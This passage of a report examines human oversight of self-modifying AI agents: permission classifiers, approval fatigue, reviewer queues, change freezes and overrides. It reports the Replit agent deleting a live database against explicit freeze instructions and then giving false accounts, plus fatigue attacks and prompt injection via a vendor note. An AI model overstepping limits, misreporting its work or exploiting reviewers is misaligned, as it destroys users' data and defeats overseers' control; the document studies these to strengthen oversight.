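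On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process, which adds further reasoning, wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the added reasoning also led to more misses. On 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, a rough figure given the small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

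The classifier's default rules forbid the agent from changing its own permission settings, which directly protects the gate. The exemption for project files is more worrying for self-modification. If an agent's instructions or memory are ordinary files in the project folder, the agent could edit them without a check unless the operator or the product handles them separately.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

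The fallback is useful because repeated blocks suggest that either the agent or the classifier is handling the task wrongly, and a person may be able to tell which. It also gives the person the most suspicious requests of the session. A user who has seen few prompts so far should at least be less tired than the testers were. For an improvement loop that runs at night, stopping is the better default because the edits can wait until morning.

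Attackers can still find weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

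Evidence from ordinary use supports the experiment's result, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

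### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval requests after seeing a lot of them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reader might approve just as many. A more informative comparison is with the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, which Anthropic found users reject 39% of the time. Many of those users probably wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger, but they were clearly reading the plans and willing to refuse.

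Users who tire of approving requests also turn the gate off. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing or damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had blanket approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

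A gate that learns from past approvals can make careless approval permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the airline's manager approved the last forty prompt edits without reading them, a system that inferred a rule from those approvals would release the forty-first without anyone deciding that it should.

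According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to tire reviewers deliberately.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates such an attack, in which the attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions to a person, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard refers only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes a reviewer who is perfect when fresh and gets steadily worse after 25 reviews, so the exact numbers mean little. But a self-modifying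 agent that learns from customers is exposed to the same attack, because anyone who can provoke many trivial edits can overload the reviewer.

### What attentive reviewers miss

Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue cannot explain most of the misses. People did much better in two smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Reviewers in this group | Bad requests | Share refused |
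|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | 1,053 paid testers | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The middle row comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, documents and purchasing. In that experiment and Yan's, reviewing was the whole task and bad requests were common, while Anthropic's testers were doing coding work and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The requests also differed in difficulty, and none of the experiments varied how often bad requests appeared, so they can't show how much frequency matters.

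Good automated checks could make human reviewers less alert if their alertness depends heavily on how often they see bad changes. The Self-Healing Harness rejected nearly half of the rules it replayed, so someone reading the raw proposals would have seen bad ones often. A reviewer who read only the rules that passed would find far fewer problems, and those would be harder to spot.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this harder kind of fault. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent and recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence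 that would have revealed the defect, and some misread evidence they had.

Reviewers of self-edits will usually face silent defects, because automated tests should already have rejected edits with visible failures. Claude Code's caching bug was also silent, and it passed several reviews. Taking an active part in the process doesn't guarantee that people pay attention, either. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, a participant described long exchanges with an AI system that consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

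A reviewer of the airline's new prompt line therefore needs to do more than confirm that the tests passed. The reviewer could look for a conversation in which the line would do harm, such as the stranded passenger's, and run it. This takes longer than reading a test report but produces evidence that isn't in the report.

### Approval boards

Companies often respond to missed faults by requiring approval from someone more senior or further from the work. The 2019 *State of DevOps Report*, by the software delivery research programme DORA, found that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

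DORA suggests that such approval could even make failures more likely, because when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them together, and a large release is riskier than a small one. The data supported this explanation. People far from the work may also fail to see what a change will affect. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, backed by automated tests and monitoring. This still keeps authors from approving their own changes. Boards remain useful for coordinating teams and for decisions that trade business risk against speed.

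The research compared organisations that had chosen their own processes, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. It also predates agents that write their own changes. The batching problem would still apply to the airline, however. If its improvement loop proposes an edit every week and a board meets once a month, four or five edits may go live together. If passengers then complain, staff will have to work out which edit, or combination of edits, caused the trouble.

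### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Several outages at Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026 led to reports that the company had tightened human approval of AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes much of that account.

The December interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed sources, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports an allegation that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create" the environment.

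Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Afterwards it required peer review for access to production systems. Neither account describes a reviewer who looked at the change and missed the fault.

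Amazon's retail site had a series of failures in early March 2026. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March, Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered an incident in which customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and the site lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, a change made to the live system without the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders.

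The following week, managers discussed the outages at a regular operations meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for the meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

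Amazon said the report of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools was false. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

According to NDTV, the internal documents set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Both accounts could be partly right. If the reset covered every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, it would not have been a special rule for engineers who use AI.

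A senior sign-off might not have prevented these outages either. The change on 5 March bypassed the approval process, as the Grok edit of May 2025 had done at xAI, so an approver would have had no chance to catch it. In the case of the outdated wiki, an experienced colleague might have recognised the bad advice, but only by checking the facts behind it. None of these accounts gives failure rates from before and after the reset, so they don't show whether the extra reviewers helped. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that human review is not necessarily the gold standard, because people are inconsistent.

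### The reviewer's queue

Even a reviewer who never tires has a limited capacity, and delays become long well before the reviewer reaches it. Suppose one person can review μ edits an hour and λ arrive. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an edit's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

At 10 reviews and 8 arrivals an hour, W is 1/2 hour, or 30 minutes. The review takes 6 of those minutes, and the change waits for the other 24.

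| Edits arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 increases the work by less than a fifth but quadruples the delay, because edits don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, a reviewer with plenty of spare time soon catches up, while one with almost none stays behind for hours. At 9.5 arrivals, an average of 19 edits are waiting or under review.

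The model assumes that edits arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that these conditions last long enough for the queue to settle. Real queues will differ. For example, an improvement loop that delivers all its edits at 3 a.m. will leave a backlog by morning, even if the daily average looks manageable. This reviewer would need more than 14 hours to read the 144 rules from an average run of the Self-Healing Harness.

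Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two split the edits between them. If both must read every edit, as they would in a team of two under Amazon's two-reviewer requirement, each still has 8 edits an hour to read. The average delay is then at least 30 minutes, because each edit waits for whichever reviewer finishes last.

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, skimming each edit in three minutes instead of six would cut the average delay from two hours to under six minutes. A manager who tracked only the delay would see this as an improvement. An operator should therefore measure how many bad edits reviewers catch as well as how quickly they work, and limit how many edits the loop may propose when the queue gets long.

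*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who begins to tire after 50 reviews. If the guard refers 72% of actions to the reviewer instead of all of them, the share of dangerous actions that get through falls from 39% to 22%, including those the guard wrongly allows. The best referral rate depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agents.

### Review designs that experiments support

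Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine in a prompt that shows only the last step.

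Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens for 12 decisions. The most elaborate screen quoted the user's original restriction, stated what the action would do (in this case, include an attachment that came from raw invoice rows), and linked that statement to the recorded events behind it. It contained the same facts as the full log in a different arrangement.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
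|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the rearranged information, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30. Reviews with the best screen took twice as long as those with the short description, and the same increase in the airline's queue would cut the reviewer's capacity from 10 edits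 an hour to 5.

For a self-edit, the equivalent screen would show the conversations that led to the new line and the operator's relevant rules, along with the usual comparison and dry run. Software outside the agent should assemble it, because an agent's own summary could leave out the important part. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which builds the record from the agent's actions, detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. A summary from such a monitor would not help a reviewer catch the violations it missed.

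Support for asking fewer questions is more mixed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which a model chose when users should confirm an agent's progress during a task. This took less total time than checking only at the end, mainly because users caught early mistakes before the agent built on them, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show whether people would catch more of the harmful changes.

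Yan found that people can make worse decisions when they get fewer approval prompts. One group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the user's request (40%), compared with 60% among people who were asked about every action.

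People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but Yan's design can't establish the cause, and the later recruits all went into this group instead of being assigned at random. Some approvals were also reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that few people would mind.

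For self-modification, making each decision larger as well as less frequent is more promising. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand as a whole. Instead of approving dozens of single lines, an airline manager could decide once a week what the improvement loop may work on and what it must leave alone. The loop could still release the edits one at a time, which avoids the large batches that DORA warns about. No experiment covered here compares this with line-by-line approval of self-edits, so an operator would have to measure the results.

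One way to measure how well reviewers catch bad changes is to occasionally put a known bad edit in the queue and record whether the reviewer rejects it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes planting errors this way for people who check AI-generated research, and suggests that repeated tests could also show whether reviewers' ability is declining. It cautions that the score covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

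Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people one planted test. It shows that planting bad edits can measure how well people detect them, but not that regular planting makes reviewers better. Reviewers may become more alert if they expect bad edits, or they may learn to recognise the planted ones.

At the airline, the gate would need to secretly mark each planted edit so that it could never be installed, even if a reviewer approved it. Measuring the catch rate would also take a long time or several reviewers. At one planted edit a week, collecting 50 results would take nearly a year, and if reviewers caught 25 of the 50, the 95% margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points either way.

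## Change freezes during incidents and releases

A change freeze temporarily blocks all edits, so it does not depend on a reviewer spotting the bad ones. This is useful when a mistake would be unusually harmful, but it also delays good edits, some of which may be repairs. Another difficulty is that a self-modifying agent's behaviour can keep changing while its code is frozen.

### What each kind of freeze is for

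During an incident, a freeze keeps the system from changing while people look for the cause. Suppose the airline's agent starts cancelling the wrong bookings at noon, the improvement loop installs a new rule at 12:20, and the wrongful cancellations stop at 12:30. The rule may have fixed the fault, hidden it or had nothing to do with it. Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code, where two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A loop can also respond to a temporary fault with a lasting change. If the booking system is down for two hours, the loop may add a rule that the agent should ask passengers to call back later, and that rule will stay in place after the system is repaired.

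A freeze before a release ensures that the released version is the one somebody tested. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, their study of freezes at Meta, that this was the usual meaning of "code freeze" for decades. In the Linux project, the stabilisation period before a release averaged 62 days. The airline has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a live test of a prompt takes nine days and the loop edits the prompt every week, the result applies to a prompt no longer in use. The airline can freeze one copy for testing and release while the loop works on another.

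Companies also freeze changes at peak periods, when an outage would affect the most people. Amazon's Prime Video blocks releases during live sport, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). Meta freezes changes around holidays and special events. It also has lighter freezes at weekends, mainly to spare its engineers by delaying outages until Monday.

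### The failure allowance

A freeze can also start because a service has failed too often. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Engineers often call this allowance an error budget. Once outages have used it up, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Partial failures can count in proportion, so a fault that breaks 5% of conversations would take 14.4 hours to use up the same allowance.

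If the 30 days are a rolling window, a single 50-minute outage keeps the service over its limit for nearly a month, until the day of the outage drops out of the window. A freeze that long has to allow reliability fixes, or the team could not do the work that the freeze is meant to give them time for.

Uptime is a poor measure for an AI agent, because an agent can respond to every message and still do harm. ChatGPT was running normally while GPT-4o flattered its users, so an allowance based on uptime would not have triggered a freeze. The airline could add an allowance for specific harms. With 30,000 conversations a month, a limit of 0.1% would permit 30 cancellations that the passenger had not confirmed, and the 31st would suspend the improvement loop. The airline would need a verifier to detect these cancellations. It would also need some margin for chance, because if the true rate were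 exactly 0.1%, the count would exceed 30 in nearly half of all months.

### A freeze from start to finish

If the airline wants to freeze its agent from 18 December to 4 January, someone responsible for the service declares the freeze and announces its dates. In an incident, the person leading the response should be able to declare one immediately, without a meeting. A failure allowance can also trigger a freeze under a rule everyone accepted beforehand, which avoids an argument with a team eager to release. At Meta, quality engineers, software engineers and managers plan each freeze together, comparing the share of changes it would hold back with the share of outages it would probably catch.

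The airline then lists what the freeze covers. "The agent" is too vague, because staff could reasonably read it as the code, the prompt or both. The list should name the prompt, tools, skills, memory, settings, permissions and model version. The freeze can also be narrow. For a one-off event, Meta freezes only the functions the event depends on.

Software has to enforce the list. Meta's tools block a frozen change when a developer tries to merge it into the shared code. At the airline, the program that installs approved edits would refuse all of them until the end date, and the improvement loop would lose its write access. A program could also store a hash of each item on the list on the first day, then recompute the hashes every night and compare them with the stored ones. A mismatch would show that an item had changed despite the freeze.

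Some exceptions should apply throughout the freeze. Staff must be able to restore an earlier version, because otherwise a faulty edit that went live on 17 December would stay in place until the freeze ended. They also need to be able to apply security fixes, make repairs for an incident in progress and switch features off.

Any other change needs an emergency exception. Its record should contain the reason, the names of the requester and the approver, the hash of the exact change, the expiry time, and what the live system contained afterwards. The permission should expire automatically, and someone who took no part in the decision should review the exception soon after.

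*Avoid code freezes*, the UK Ministry of Justice's guidance for its software teams, warns that exceptions to a freeze can prolong an incident. Staff have to follow an unfamiliar process under pressure, often outside working hours, and the one person who can approve the change may be unreachable. The airline could reduce this risk by using its ordinary release process with one extra approval, naming deputies for the approver, and practising the process before December.

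Exceptions can let many changes through a freeze. During a three-day freeze at Meta in July 2023, about 740 of every 1,000 changes went ahead without interruption and the tool held 260. Developers released 88 of those, about a third, by selecting a reason from a list that Meta had approved in advance. They asked someone else to approve another 10, and fewer than 30% of those requests succeeded. The remaining 170 or so changes waited for the freeze to end. An agent should not choose its own reason from such a list, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any edit.

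A release freeze ends on its stated date, and an incident freeze ends when the service is stable and the team understands what went wrong. Staff then check the exceptions made during the freeze, confirm that no temporary permissions remain, and decide what to do with the edits that are waiting.

### What a code freeze leaves moving

A company that froze only its code releases would leave much of a self-modifying agent free to change.

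| What can still change | How | What would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent saves notes as it works, or a nightly job rewrites the file | Save new notes in a separate store that the agent does not load |
| Prompt and skills | An optimiser runs on a schedule | Let it propose edits but refuse to install them |
| Weights | A scheduled job retrains the model | Suspend the job and keep the current version in service |
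| Remote settings | Someone changes a value on a central server, and running systems pick it up | Freeze the settings server too |
| The supplier's model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same product name | Ask for a fixed version, if the supplier offers one |

Changes at the coding platform Replit illustrate several rows of the table. On 17 April 2026, Replit (2026) announced that its agent's "Power" mode now ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and that requests would go to the new model automatically. Two months earlier, Replit (2026) had moved the compression of the agent's memory into the background. Users had previously seen a message and waited more than 30 seconds. This is more convenient, but it removes a visible sign that the memory has changed. Replit's documentation also describes memories, workspace-wide instructions, skills, scheduled routines and automatic choice of model. A customer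 could leave an app's code untouched for a month while all of these changed.

A freeze on code alone does not prevent outages caused by other kinds of changes. Meta (2025) reports that code changes cause more of its production incidents than any other source, but that configuration changes are another large category. A freeze on prompt edits alone still allows code changes that alter a system's instructions. xAI, for example, said that a code update restored Grok's discarded instructions.

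A change saved before a freeze can also take effect during it. Hermes Agent loads its saved notes when a session begins, so a note saved the evening before a freeze may not affect behaviour until the next morning. The airline should start fresh sessions when the freeze begins and test what they load.

Freezing memory completely would make some agents worse at their jobs. If a passenger corrects a phone number on 20 December, the agent should remember it. The airline could let the agent save facts about one passenger's case while barring new rules that apply to everybody. It would need to draw that line carefully, because "this passenger always wants a refund" is a fact about one passenger but works as a rule.

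The supplier's model is the hardest part to freeze. The Ministry of Justice notes that many suppliers do not follow a customer's freeze, because they have other customers who need the changes. If the airline cannot get a fixed model version, it can run a set of saved conversations every day and check whether the results shift. Chance variation would hide all but fairly large shifts.

### The Replit deletion

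In July 2025, Replit's agent erased a live database during a freeze that existed only as instructions to the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July. The user, Jason Lemkin, is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with the agent, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

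Lemkin's instructions not to change anything included eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit at the time used a single database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. After some queries returned no data, the agent ran commands that erased the live records. SaaStr says it was impossible to enforce a true freeze on Replit at the time.

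Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. This reply is weak evidence of why the commands ran, because the model generated it after the event in response to an accusation, though many accounts repeat it as the explanation. The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored is easier to explain. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of history, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget. Press reports in the AI Incident Database also describe invented test results and about 4,000 fictitious users.

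Masad publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and promised several fixes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin would also receive compensation.

| Promise in July 2025 | What Replit has done |
|---|---|
| Separate the development and live databases | Done; the agent can no longer modify the live database that Replit manages |
| Improve rollback | Added one-click restoration of code, conversation and database, by SaaStr's account |
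| Give the agent the right documentation | Done, by SaaStr's account |
| Build staging environments | Users can now test an update on a temporary copy of the live app |
| Add a mode for planning without changes | Released in September 2025, but no longer a separate mode |

Separating the databases was the most important fix because it removed the access that made the deletion possible. Replit's *Production databases* explains that the agent now reads live data from a read-only copy. Structural changes, such as removing a column, still reach the live database when the user publishes an update. If such a change could delete data, Replit warns the user and waits for approval before applying it.

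The separation took much longer for some apps than for others. Under the old system, copying an app could leave both apps, and their published versions, connected to one database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion. As Replit describes it, the restriction covers only Replit's own live database. If an app instead uses an outside database, with credentials that the user has stored on the platform, the user would have to restrict the agent's access to it separately.

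The planning mode has worked less well. Replit (2025) released it on 5 September. Replit's *Plan Mode* described it as letting the agent discuss a project without modifying its code or data until the user clicked "Start building". But for a time the mode did not work if the user switched it on after sending a first message. Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026), a list of updates, acknowledged that the platform had "silently ignored" the switch. Someone who, like Lemkin, decided on a freeze partway through a project would have had a control that appeared to be on but did nothing. A user could have found the fault by asking the agent to make a trivial edit and checking whether the software refused.

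Replit has since removed the separate mode. Replit's *Plan vs build mode* advises users who want a plan and no changes to explicitly tell the agent so. A freeze on work in progress is therefore once again an instruction that the agent may or may not follow. The live app is better protected, because edits stay in the development copy until someone publishes them. A user can freeze the live app by not publishing, provided the agent cannot publish either.

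### Meta's risk-based freeze

A full freeze holds back many harmless changes to stop a few harmful ones. Meta's alternative was to let most changes through and hold only the riskiest. Mockus and colleagues tested three ways of identifying the riskiest changes, using data on past changes and the outages they had caused. Each method held back 27.3% of changes.

| How Meta chose which changes to hold | Share of outages caught |
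|---|---|
| Experts listed the riskiest folders | 38% |
| A statistical model scored each file | 56% |
| A statistical model scored each change | 61% |

Both models used logistic regression, which combines a set of measurements into a probability. In the model that scored each change, the strongest predictor by far was whether the change touched a file that had been involved in an earlier outage. Other predictors included whether the code belonged to a core service and how many lines the developer had changed. Counterintuitively, changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were more likely to cause outages, presumably because engineers take extra care over code they already consider dangerous. Engineers can therefore use the model to predict which changes are risky, but not to work out how to make them safer.

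The largest trial ran from mid-November 2023 into January. The tool held 16% of changes, and developers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the winter before, developers landed 42% more changes, while outages fell by 52% and the cost of dealing with them by 47%.

The figures are striking, but the comparison is weak. It covers two winters with no control group, and the researchers, most of them Meta employees, were evaluating a tool they had helped build. Traffic, staffing, testing and the kind of work under way could all have changed between the two years. Mockus and colleagues also do not report how many outages followed once the freeze ended, so some may have been delayed rather than prevented.

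The model's test results also seem too modest to explain a 52% fall in outages. Outages would have fallen by only 38% even if the model had caught 61% of outage-causing changes and the earlier winter had had no freeze. Both assumptions are generous, because the model would probably catch fewer when holding only 16% of changes, and the earlier winter did have a freeze. With 42% more changes landed and about a tenth held back, developers must have submitted about 58% more changes than the year before. If 39% of the harmful ones got through, outages would be 1.58 × 0.39 = 0.62 of the earlier number. Something else must have contributed to the fall. Developers may have avoided risky work once they knew about the tool, or repaired changes that it held, and both would be benefits of the tool. But unmeasured differences between the two winters could account for the rest.

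Later work has improved the models more than the evidence for them. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a team at Meta found that language models trained to rank changes by risk caught more outages than the statistical model. Holding the riskiest 10% of changes caught about 42% of outages, compared with 28% for the statistical model, and holding the riskiest half caught 89%, compared with 85%. Meta's 2025 update credits the tool with helping to eliminate major freezes, though it also mentions teams that have only shortened theirs. During one partner event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. Meta describes the effect on its services as minimal but doesn't report how many outages occurred. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) covers work on choosing better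 reviewers for the riskiest changes.

Kurup and colleagues built a similar model for Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause incidents but a freeze blocks every change. In tests on past changes, the model caught 79% of the harmful ones, and 93% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, out of 1,000 changes with 50 harmful ones, it would hold 43 and release 957, of which about 11 would cause incidents. That may still be too many during a football match. The data included only 149 harmful changes, and the tests did not check whether a model trained on earlier changes works on later ones, as real use would require. Prime Video had not yet used the model during a live event.

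Kurup and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the changes directly. It caught nearly as many of the harmful ones, but only 16% of its warnings were correct, so it would have held about 250 changes to catch 39 of the 50 harmful ones.

None of these models scores edits to prompts or memory. Their most useful evidence, such as a file's outage history or code structure, has no obvious equivalent for a new sentence in a prompt. The size of an edit would be a poor guide, since the length limits that made Claude Code worse were two sentences long. Until someone builds and tests a risk model for self-edits, the airline has little basis for deciding which edits are safe enough to release in a peak period, so a full freeze on self-edits is easier to justify than a full freeze on code.

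### Whether freezes store up risk

Critics argue that freezes postpone problems. The Ministry of Justice tells its teams to avoid freezes whenever possible, because people rush out unfinished work before the freeze starts and then release a large batch when it ends. DORA makes a similar point about the batches of changes that build up while teams wait for slow approval boards.

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, and the airline holds back 50 changes. The probability that at least one is faulty is

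1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The freeze does not change how many faults the airline should expect. With 50 changes and a 2% chance of a fault in each, the expected number is 50 × 0.02 = 1, whether the airline releases them all on the first working day of January or one at a time through December. The chance of at least one fault is also 64% in both cases, so that figure is a weaker argument against the freeze than it sounds. The freeze does change when a fault arrives and what arrives with it.

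Releasing the changes together makes a fault harder to deal with. With 50 changes, staff may have to halve the batch repeatedly to find the faulty one, which takes about six rounds if only one change is faulty and a test can detect it. Fifty changes also form 1,225 pairs, any of which might interact badly. Undoing the whole batch would stop the harm but also remove the good changes.

Suppose a fault does k times as much harm per hour during the frozen period as afterwards, and staff take m times as long to find and undo it when it arrives in a batch. Ignoring any harm from delaying changes, the freeze reduces total harm if k > m.

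For example, suppose a fault normally costs the airline $1,000 an hour and takes three hours to fix, so it costs $3,000. At Christmas, with four times as many passengers, it would cost $12,000. If the airline freezes changes over Christmas and releases them together in January, and the batch doubles the repair time, the fault costs $6,000, half as much. Releasing the changes separately in January would reduce that to $3,000. In an ordinary fortnight, a freeze followed by a batch release would raise the cost from $3,000 to $6,000.

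A freeze can also delay repairs. If one of the held changes would have fixed a fault that costs $500 a day, holding it for 18 days costs $9,000, which is as much as the Christmas freeze saves even when the held changes are released carefully afterwards. This is a strong reason to let repairs through during a freeze.

The same comparison applies to the other kinds of freeze. A weekend freeze only moves outages to Monday, but it can reduce the harm if staff fix them faster then. An incident freeze is usually short and helps staff end the incident sooner, so few changes accumulate. A pre-release freeze helps only if someone uses the time to test. When a service has used up its failure allowance, stopping new features only postpones their faults unless the team also repairs what caused the earlier failures. If those failures came from a supplier, freezing the airline's own changes may do nothing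 about them.

The Ministry of Justice accepts a freeze only under six conditions. The freeze must cover one system or a small related group, last a few days at most, and happen when no other work is planned. The team must have little confidence that it can change the system safely, and no easier way to raise that confidence soon. It must also plan work that reduces the need for future freezes, and everyone affected must understand how to request an exception. The guidance concerns code that people write, and its review date passed in 2024. The airline's 18-day freeze would be too long under these conditions. But most operators could fairly claim low confidence in self-edits, given how many harmful ones pass the usual tests.

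A self-modifying agent's backlog is also less worth keeping than a human team's. Developers who have spent three weeks on a feature will want to release it, but an improvement loop can produce new proposals with little effort. Most of the old ones go stale as soon as the first takes effect, because the loop wrote and tested them against the frozen prompt. The airline also could not give each of 50 edits its own live test, since at nine days each they would take more than a year. It should discard the queue in January, keep the conversation records, and let the loop start again from the current prompt. It should also mix in records from quieter months, because a loop that learned only from Christmas week would write rules for stranded passengers and apply them to everyone.

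## Stopping, overriding and reversing a running AI system

A change freeze does not stop harm an agent is already causing, because the agent keeps running. If the airline's agent is cancelling the wrong bookings, someone has to override it. A supervisor whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to use it, so operators need milder options as well.

### Forms of override

The table runs roughly from the mildest form of override to the strongest, using the airline as the example.

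| Override | What it stops | What it leaves running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new work | New conversations | Open conversations and background jobs | New passengers wait |
| Block one kind of action | Every use of the cancellation tool | All other actions, including other routes to the same result | Staff handle cancellations |
| Pin an earlier version | Behaviour that came with recent edits | The agent, on its older instructions | The airline loses the good edits too |
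| Hand control to a person | The agent's decisions | Scheduled jobs the agent has already set up | Staff time and slower answers |
| Revoke credentials | Every action that needs those credentials | The agent's program, with any other access it has | Tasks break off halfway |
| Shut down | The agent's program | Refunds and emails already passed to other systems | The whole service |

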